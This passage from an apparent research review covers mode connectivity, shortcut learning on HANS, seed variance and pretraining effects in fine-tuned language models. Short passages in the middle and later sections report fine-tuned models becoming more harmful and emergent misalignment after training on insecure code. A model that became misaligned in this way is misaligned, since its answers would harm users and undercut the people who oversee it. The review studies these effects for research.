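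None of the 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on the word-overlap pairs, so models can be connected to one another and still all fail under the same shift. The larger cluster is hardly robust either. Its mean score of 30% is worse than guessing, and its standard deviation is 11 points. Cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in these scores, calculated from each cluster's size, mean and standard deviation. Most of the variation is between models in the larger cluster, which are on the same side of the barrier, so *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match when it describes sorting the models by connection as essentially equivalent to sorting them by HANS score.

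Models in the larger cluster also have a shortcut, which is that they are more likely than those in the smaller cluster to accept any complete clause from the premise. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, while the smaller one treats a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. A model in the smaller cluster might do better with "If the artist slept" simply because it treats the word "if", wherever it appears, as evidence against entailment.

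Fine-tuning on one dataset led to more than one basin, which is important for the argument from robustness. Two models from different MNLI clusters have the same base, and their MNLI scores differ by only around half a point. They meet the argument's premises almost perfectly, yet the straight line between their weights can cross a barrier on MNLI itself. The networks with exchanged neurons showed that this was possible in principle, but these are ordinary language models fine-tuned with the standard recipe.

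### How firm the clusters are

Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models at several stages of fine-tuning to check whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it as training went on. A model's eventual strategy may therefore be partly predictable early in fine-tuning. Gaps on the training data were also closely related to HANS scores, so such a prediction would not need a separate test set.

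Sharpness was a poor predictor of HANS accuracy, which counts against the possibility that models relying on shortcuts sit in sharper minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of −0.65 even when the gaps were computed from only 256 examples. The correlation was −0.49 when the clusters were based on the ordinary loss barrier.

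But the clusters also differ in ID accuracy, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge. The half-point difference on MNLI is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the larger cluster, while the difference on HANS is 1.9 times. On QQP, the ID difference is seven standard deviations and the PAWS-QQP difference is 2.4. The barrier could therefore be separating slightly better models from slightly worse ones that also happen to fail on the diagnostic set.

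Juneja and colleagues reply that the two clusters' scores overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that models that resist the clause shortcut tend to have lower MNLI accuracy, which would be odd if general quality explained everything. They concede that the PAWS-QQP test may not capture what distinguishes the QQP clusters. They also measured ID accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation set, which makes their link harder to interpret. Plain distance in weight space also produced strong clusters, so it isn't certain that the barrier matters more than distance.

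### Why other experiments found no split

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but when Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, the models did much better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters. Gueta and colleagues also used RoBERTa and found one region per dataset. Qin and colleagues found no barrier between T5 models trained on MNLI. The base model is not the only difference between these experiments.

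| Experiment | Base model | What the test scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | BERT | Mixtures with mixed heads | Two clusters |
| Juneja and colleagues | RoBERTa | Mixtures with mixed heads | Barriers, but no clear clusters |
| Gueta and colleagues | RoBERTa | Mixtures with a newly trained head | One region per dataset |
| Qin and colleagues | T5 | Mixtures of models that need no head | No notable drop |

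The RoBERTa result is weaker evidence for a single basin than it first appears. The convexity gaps between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but they did not sort the models into groups. Gueta and colleagues could have missed such barriers because they trained a new head for every mixture. The two findings about RoBERTa may both be correct, since the lower layers could keep useful features all along the line between two models while the mixed head no longer maps them to the right outputs.

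The other studies also compared few models, so they could easily have missed a minority of unusual runs. If RoBERTa models split 88 to 12 as the BERT models did, five random runs would all come from the larger cluster 53% of the time. If T5 models split the same way, three random pairs would each fall within a single cluster 49% of the time. Finding no barrier in samples this small is only modest evidence that none exists.

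Randomly initialised new weights may be part of the cause. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's head first and then fine-tuned the whole model, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, the gaps shrank and the clear clusters disappeared. With the head already trained, every run began full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. T5 needs no new head, and Qin and colleagues saw a sharp drop between models for the same task only when adapters started from different random values. The CoLA runs, which varied the order of the data but not the head's starting weights, produced only one outlier in 48, though this could also be due to the task.

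Learning rate is another possible explanation. Juneja and colleagues trained all their BERT models at the standard rate of 0.00002, so their results do not show whether a lower rate would have prevented barriers between them. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between image models mainly at high rates.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that larger language models tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse. Barriers between fine-tuned models might therefore be rarer at larger sizes. But the direction from one fine-tuned model to another is not random, and they also found that harmful fine-tuning moves a model in nearly the worst possible direction, so tolerance of random changes doesn't guarantee that barriers are absent.

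The barriers between RoBERTa models do not correspond to HANS scores, and the reason is unknown. The models may differ in a strategy that HANS does not test, or the barriers may be unrelated to strategy. Retraining the head on mixtures of the 100 BERT models, which are public, would at least show whether Gueta and colleagues' test can detect a known split.

### Straight paths and shared mechanisms

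In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied the link between barriers and strategies in image networks, where they could control which cue a model used. They consider two models' mechanisms similar if the same changes to the input leave both models unaffected. For example, changing the background affects a model that relies on it but not one that recognises animals by shape.

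Researchers added a small box to photographs from ten classes, with its position indicating the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it ignored it. A curved path found by training connected the two kinds of network with little loss, but a straight line did not, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. They conjecture from such results that two models use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for reordering and similar symmetries. They prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

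In their fine-tuning experiments, networks with equal scores used different strategies. They trained a network on images of which 80% had the telltale box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning used a small learning rate. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the network represent each class the same way with and without the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

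| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Box in the right place for the class | 98.4 | 70.0 |
| Box in a random place | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Right box, but a random picture | 90.9 | 9.7 |

The two networks perform equally well on images without boxes. When there is a box, the first network still relies on it, even if the picture shows something else, while the second does not use it. Ordinary fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates generally left networks linearly connected to their starting point and still dependent on the box. Large learning rates created a barrier between the network and its starting point and removed the dependence. The second term in the new method targets the box directly, so the method's success does not prove that a barrier alone changes the mechanism, though Lubana and colleagues found that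 both terms were necessary.

The conjecture applies in only one direction. A straight path can also join models that use different cues, as the adjective and star models show. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it requires two mechanisms of similar complexity, but they treat such cases as mainly theoretical. The BERT models give some reason to doubt that, because models in the larger cluster vary widely in how often word overlap leads them to a wrong answer. These may be differences of degree, with every model using the same cues in different proportions. Even so, models with no barrier between them differed greatly in behaviour.

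Curved paths are less informative still. Juneja and colleagues trained a path with bends between a BERT model that relied on word overlap and one that resisted it. The MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along the path, but the HANS loss peaked between the two models. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' code kept the pairs of networks close together, so the published curves joined nearby solutions. However, their own method does find low-loss paths between independently trained image networks of many designs.

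### Seeds and shortcuts in later models

Recent papers still find the word-overlap shortcut. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs. A method for finding and suppressing shortcuts raised the word-overlap score to 54.3% on average over three seeds, with a reported spread of 18.9 points. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many as the smaller BERT, scored 91.7% on MNLI and 98.9% on HANS pairs whose correct answer is entailment, but only 42.3% on the rest. These results show that the shortcut persists in a larger model, but they are single scores, so they don't show how much it varies between seeds.

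The fine-tuning data can strengthen the shortcut in models of this size. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on MNLI, then trained it further on artificial examples in which word overlap always meant entailment. The model's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer fell sharply towards zero.

A larger model can vary more from run to run than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on MRPC, a small dataset of paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT Base and 2.24 for BERT Large. Much of the variation for BERT Base came from which examples happened to be in the test set. Without that effect, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. These figures are for ID accuracy, where one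 would expect seeds to matter least. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights or the data order left ID accuracy the same but often moved OOD accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

For large generative models, most of the evidence on seeds concerns safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. The variation was largest for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

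Schreiber and Goldstein compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, using two seeds. In three of their 12 open models, the insecure version was significantly more misaligned with one seed but not with the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference in misalignment was 0.99 with the first seed and 2.06 with the second. Two seeds are too few to tell how much of this variation is due to chance, and getting a significant result with only one of them does not prove that the two runs differ.

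There is also evidence of stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varying the learning schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model. Some runs seemed better at first, but their advantage shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, so at least part of it was noise. They did not vary the seed, and they note that the runs could have reached different minima that all produce the same misalignment.

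The effect of the seed may depend on the base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned seven small Transformers on an artificial task about the positions of cities, using 14 different data orders for each. Some base models generalised well with nearly every order, and others generalised badly with nearly every order. Only those in between depended heavily on the fine-tuning seed, and high ID accuracy did not predict which models would generalise. BERT may be an in-between case for word order, with pretraining that let it use sentence structure but did not make this the default. That would fit the wide spread of its HANS scores and RoBERTa's better results, but it is a guess from a much simpler setting.

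## Pretraining as the common cause

Starting from a good base model might make fine-tuned language models both robust and connected, without either property depending on the other. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. In image networks, pretraining both improved transfer and removed barriers. Models fine-tuned from different bases are usually not connected, and models from one base can have either property without the other. But robustness and connection respond differently to the details of pretraining. A small amount of pretraining was enough to connect two fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, whereas OOD accuracy can vary sevenfold between base models that differ only in their seed.

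### The causal claim

Suppose the base model affects both how well fine-tuned models transfer and whether they are linearly connected, but neither of these affects the other. More pretraining should then improve both. Fine-tuning one of the models from a different base should break the connection, even if both models still do the task well. Among pairs of models from the same base, good transfer should not make a connection more likely.

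The last prediction is easy to miss because a common cause makes its effects occur together. In a hypothetical example, 100 pairs of models come from a good base and 100 from a poor one. Of the pairs from the good base, 90% transfer well and 90% are connected, while both figures are 20% for the poor base. Within each group, the two properties are independent.

| Base | Pairs that transfer well | Connected pairs among them | Pairs that transfer badly | Connected pairs among them |
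|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Poor | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both together | 110 | 85 (77%) | 90 | 25 (28%) |

Across the whole collection, pairs that transfer well are nearly three times as likely to be connected as pairs that don't, but within either row, pairs are equally likely to be connected whether or not they transfer well. An OOD score therefore adds no information about connection once the base is known.

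Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT with networks that had little or no pretraining, which is like comparing the two rows. Qin and colleagues' inference is about two models from the same base, so it needs an association within a row.

### Image networks with and without pretraining

Neyshabur and colleagues trained copies of the image network ResNet-50, some starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. They trained them on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick doodles from the DomainNet collection, using 50,000 images of each kind.

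Accuracy did not drop along the line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, but it dropped clearly between those of two networks trained from scratch. Giving the second pair identical random starting weights made the drop only slightly smaller. A shared starting point was therefore not enough to prevent the drop, and it had to be pretrained. Neyshabur and colleagues also extended the lines past the fine-tuned networks to find the edge of the basin. Inside the basin, test error on DomainNet pictures stayed within about half a percentage point of its average.

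The table gives the distances between networks in weight space.

| Training images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch | A fine-tuned network and its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Doodles | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On X-rays, a barrier separated the networks trained from scratch even though they were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference. If both fine-tuned networks moved equally far from the base, the figures imply that the cosine similarity between their task vectors was roughly 0.64 on X-rays and between 0.3 and 0.4 on the other images.

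The fine-tuned networks also had more similar activations than networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues compared five parts of the network on X-rays, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. In the first four parts, the score was between 0.41 and 0.82 for fine-tuned networks and below 0.01 for networks trained from scratch. In the last part, where features are most specific to the task, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04.

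The evidence about mistakes is weaker. On clip art, exactly one of the two fine-tuned networks was right on 1,203 images, compared with 1,631 for the two trained from scratch. But the networks trained from scratch were much less accurate (58% against 74%). After allowing for accuracy, κ is about 0.78 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the pair trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch therefore failed on the same images about as consistently as the fine-tuned ones, even though a barrier lay between them and their activations had almost nothing in common. On X-rays, however, the fine-tuned pair shared a larger proportion of its mistakes for all five diseases.

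DomainNet has the same 345 kinds of object in every style, so Neyshabur and colleagues could test transfer and connection on the same networks. Pretrained networks consistently did better than networks trained from scratch on a style they had not been trained on. There was also no barrier between pretrained networks fine-tuned on different styles, and accuracy rose in the middle of the line between them. Pretraining improved both transfer and connection while the architecture and the new training data stayed the same. This is good evidence for the first prediction, although the experiments used images and compared pretraining only with no pretraining.

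### Connection early in pretraining

Qin and colleagues tested how much pretraining a language model needs. They pretrained RoBERTa-base again on Wikipedia and books, the same sources BERT used, and saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned two copies on MNLI with different starting values, then scored mixtures of the two.

Connection improved with pretraining for both full fine-tuning and adapters. With full fine-tuning, checkpoints past 6,250 steps showed no drop. At 2,048 passages per step, that is 12.8 million passages, or 5% of the 256 million in BERT's pretraining. A language model can evidently reach this kind of connection long before it is fully trained. However, both copies in each pair learned from the same MNLI data. Qin and colleagues also did not measure OOD accuracy, so the experiment supports only the first half of the prediction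 that more pretraining improves both connection and OOD accuracy.

They also fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on MNLI and another on SST-2, two tasks whose solutions they count as disconnected. But as pretraining continued, the part of the line where mixtures did well on both tasks widened. By 60,000 steps, no mixture on the line did poorly on both. Results were similar for MNLI and QQP, the duplicate-question task.

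Qin and colleagues suggest that this closeness may explain why language models can transfer skills from one task to another. But the MNLI and SST-2 models transferred almost nothing to each other's tasks, even though pretraining had brought their good regions closer together. This fits a common cause much better than it fits robustness causing connection. In Borodin and colleagues' experiments, mixtures of specialist models also improved with longer pretraining.

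### Uneven progress in generalisation

OOD performance doesn't rise as steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of open models, on prompts where a simple pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved sum that breaks the pattern, such as 68 − 60.

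The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining. One more training step from a checkpoint hardly changed its answers, so the swings were not momentary noise. Averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent data may decide which prevails.

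The checkpoint affected the results of fine-tuning as well as these prompt tests. After training on insecure code, some checkpoints became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. Wen and colleagues also gave two checkpoints the same training in mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, better than both the one from 4.9 trillion, which scored 29.8%, and the final checkpoint. Wen and colleagues had picked these two because one did well on the prompt tests and the other badly, so the gap between two ordinary checkpoints is probably smaller.

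When the examples in a prompt had reversed sentiment labels, checkpoints' ability to follow those labels on SST-2 had a correlation of only 0.43 with their ability to do so on IMDb, even though the two datasets are closely related. Hendrycks and colleagues paired these datasets in 2020.

A little more pretraining therefore does not reliably improve generalisation, although larger models in this study generalised more often. Wen and colleagues did not interpolate between the fine-tuned models. The checkpoint at 4.9 trillion tokens shared about 92% of its pretraining with the one at 4.5 trillion, so their fine-tuned versions may well be connected despite the difference on GPQA.

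### Changing the base model

The second prediction holds up well for weights. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pretrained RoBERTa models on ChemProt, both learned the task, but performance fell sharply along the straight line between their weights. Kawamoto and colleagues found that weight updates for the same task were nearly at right angles across differently pretrained versions of CLIP.

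Behaviour is harder to predict, because separate pretraining runs on the same text might still produce similar models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early on, while the models learned how common each word is. They then diverged as the models began to use context, and from about step 2,000 they slowly became more alike again. This final convergence was faster in larger models. The predictions of the smallest models, with 14 million weights each, ended about as far apart as they began, even though the models' loss kept falling. On rare words, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start.

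Yang and Park show how much such differences can matter after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city is identified by an arbitrary code and its coordinates are never given, so a model has to learn the map from the statements. The models differed only in the seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the data.

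The fine-tuning task was new. Given four cities, the model had to find the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two, to within 10 degrees. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The OOD test mixed cities from both groups.

The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, and median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 20.5%, which 62 of the 278 did. These are the best scores during fine-tuning, so the final scores could be lower.

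Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalise. It correlated with OOD accuracy at −0.41, but only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 30%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, and OOD accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The fine-tuning seed had a smaller effect than the base model. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the base models, chosen at random, with ten seeds each. The base model accounted for 74% of the variance in OOD accuracy. In a separate set of seven bases, chosen to cover the whole range, it accounted for 90%. A good base was not simply the result of lucky starting weights or a lucky data order. When the researchers recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would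 do with a different data order, or its data order with different starting weights.

The choice of base model therefore strongly affects robustness, even when the architecture, data and amount of pretraining are the same. The study does not show whether it also affects connection, because Yang and Park did not interpolate between any of the models.

### Moving a representation between models

Yang and Park also intervened on the activations that represent each city. In a separate set of models, they supplied every city's true coordinates during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and average OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% when they supplied coordinates belonging to other cities, so the gain came from the correct coordinates rather than the extra input.

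They then tried to transfer what a good model had learned to a poor one. They first continued training the poor model on ordinary pretraining text while pulling its activations towards those of the good model, then fine-tuned it on the angle task with the same pull. For comparison, they trained the poor model to imitate the good model's outputs instead. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a model whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere.

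| Training | First poor model | Second poor model | Model with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Imitating the good model's outputs | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Imitating its activations | 28.0 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

Before imitation, the first two models already chose the same next token as the good model 81% of the time. Imitating its outputs raised this to 83% and 84%, but neither model got better at the new task. Similar behaviour on familiar text did not guarantee similar generalisation after fine-tuning. Copying the internal map helped considerably, but still fell far short of the 90% that the true coordinates gave.

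The method also worked on real language models. Yang and Park took ten versions of Pythia-160M with different pretraining seeds and taught them facts about invented people, such as which city each lives in and which country each city is in. In the OOD test, the models had to name the country of people whose country was never stated in the training data. The worst of the ten versions scored 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Pulling its activations towards its own earlier state, as a control, gave 25.6%. Pulling them towards those of a stronger version gave 40.3%, and every one of these runs beat every control run.

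The transfer worked only in deep layers. In layer 2 of 12, the stronger model added nothing beyond the control. Yang and Park also tested Pythia-410M in 24 combinations of deep layer, strength of pull, source model and recipient. In 22 of them, every treated run beat every control run.

These interventions are the best evidence that the base model causes OOD performance. However, the pull towards the good model continued during fine-tuning, and in the city models the benefit largely disappeared without this pull. The experiments therefore changed the fine-tuning method as well as the starting point.

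### Knowledge that fine-tuning can use

Within one base model, some knowledge supports generalisation better than other knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, using arbitrary new facts built on old ones. For example, the model had already learned which continent each place is in. The researchers assigned an animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe, and fine-tuned the model on pairs such as Paris and crab, without stating the rule. They then asked it which animal goes with a place left out of training, such as Munich.

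They did this for 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily the original answer could be read from the model's activations. They reduced the activations for each place to 16 numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them, testing it on places it had not seen. The classifier's accuracy predicted how well the animal labels would generalise, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlations fell to between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

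Recall predicted generalisation less well. Their correlation was between 0.63 and 0.74, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the linear measure. A model can therefore recall a fact correctly and still fail to generalise from it.

The linear classifier also predicted some of the mistakes. One of its top three guesses matched the fine-tuned model's wrong answer in 21.5% of all errors, such as when a model gave Munich the animal for Asia and Asia was among the classifier's guesses for Munich. The figure was 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects. The original model's top three answers matched 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

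This supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on structure already in the base model. Unlike Yang and Park, Mehri and Schütze did not alter the representations, so something else could make a relation both linear and easy to learn. Their test also uses a milder shift than most in this literature, because the new subjects belong to the same relation as the training subjects.

### Staying close to the base

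A good base may help both properties because it lets fine-tuning succeed with small changes. For connection, a short calculation shows why. Let d be the distance between models A and B, and suppose that the loss curves downwards by at most M anywhere on the line between them. (Formally, its second derivative with respect to distance is never below −M.) Then

barrier ≤ M·d²/8.

If both models are within a distance r of the base, the distance d between them is at most 2r, so the barrier is at most M·r²/2. With M = 0.2 and r = 1, this bound is 0.1. Halving r reduces it to 0.025. The bound holds on any dataset, whether or not either model does well there.

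The shape of the loss landscape matters as well as the distance. In Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray experiment, d² was only about 60% larger for the pair of networks trained from scratch, which had a clear barrier between them, than for the pretrained pair, which had none. Pretraining probably also led to a flatter region.

Kumar and colleagues' explanation gives a similar reason to prefer small changes for robustness, since fine-tuning can damage features that its training data does not help preserve. Yang and Park found some support for this. Across 276 of their models, the total change in weights during fine-tuning correlated at −0.40 with OOD accuracy, so models that changed less tended to generalise better. Among the models that fully fitted the training data, the correlation was −0.30.

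But a correlation of −0.40 accounts for just 16% of the variance, and in most layers the weights of models that generalised well changed only 5% to 15% less than those of typical models. A 10% smaller weight change lowers the limit on the barrier by about a fifth, whereas OOD accuracy varied sevenfold. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a model with a poor map of the cities may need larger weight changes to fit the task.

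Keeping a model close to its base during fine-tuning preserves useful features only if the base has them. Yang and Park fine-tuned four models while holding their activations near the pretrained state. Two rose to between 30% and 40% on the out-of-distribution test, while the other two stayed near chance.

### Models from the same base

Earlier results show that robustness and connection do not always go together, even when models share a base. Fine-tuning made CLIP less robust but left it linearly connected to the original. Some of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models were connected although all of them relied heavily on word overlap. Barriers separated others that had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI.

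But the base can't be the only common cause. Among the 100 BERT models, a model's position relative to the two clusters helped to predict its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs. All 100 had the same base, so something that varied in fine-tuning, such as the random starting weights of the head, must also affect both position and accuracy.

### Under-trained and well-trained bases

A stronger conjecture about pretraining, proposed informally in the early 2020s, is that fine-tuning runs from a well-trained base model produce models that work in similar ways, while runs from an under-trained base produce models that work differently from one another. A well-trained base here means one close to convergence, the point where further training hardly lowers the loss. The proposed reason is that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful for a task, so every fine-tuning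 run uses it. After short pretraining, several sets seem about equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on chance.

The conjecture was meant to explain why BERT models fell into separate basins while RoBERTa and T5 models, which had more pretraining, seemed not to. It also implied that fine-tuning would give inconsistent results for large models that see most of their text only once, and more consistent results for smaller models trained for longer.

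Qin and colleagues' checkpoints are the best evidence for the conjecture, because they differ in the amount of pretraining but share the same architecture and data. But if 5% of BERT's pretraining is enough to connect copies of RoBERTa, a shortage of pretraining probably doesn't explain the barriers between BERT models. The two results may still be compatible, because the models had different training recipes and Qin and colleagues tested few pairs. The contrast with RoBERTa is also weaker than the conjecture assumes, because RoBERTa models had barriers between them too.

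Yang and Park's seven base models all had the same amount of pretraining, but some gave much more consistent results than others across 14 fine-tuning seeds. The best base scored between 34% and 45% on the OOD test, while one of the middling bases ranged from 9% to 31%. The worst scored between 5% and 10%, although there was little room to vary so close to chance. Consistency therefore depends on more than the amount of pretraining, and it doesn't imply high accuracy.

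Long pretraining also doesn't seem to determine which features a model will use. Wen and colleagues studied models pretrained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size, and these models still switched between general and shallow methods. This casts doubt on the proposed reason for the conjecture, that one set of features gradually comes to dominate. It does not refute the conjecture itself, which is about different fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint.

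Mehri and Schütze's results suggest a narrower version of the conjecture, that consistency depends on how the base represents the task. They repeated the experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model, replacing animals with 13 other categories of label. The ranking of the 70 relations by how well they generalised was almost identical for every category, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.97. But average accuracy can be this stable even if the models make different individual mistakes, and nobody interpolated between the models. Yang and Park's city models would allow a more direct test, because many of the bases already have ten or more fine-tuned copies. If the conjecture's reasoning is right, barriers should be most common between copies of the middling bases, where the fine-tuning seed matters most.
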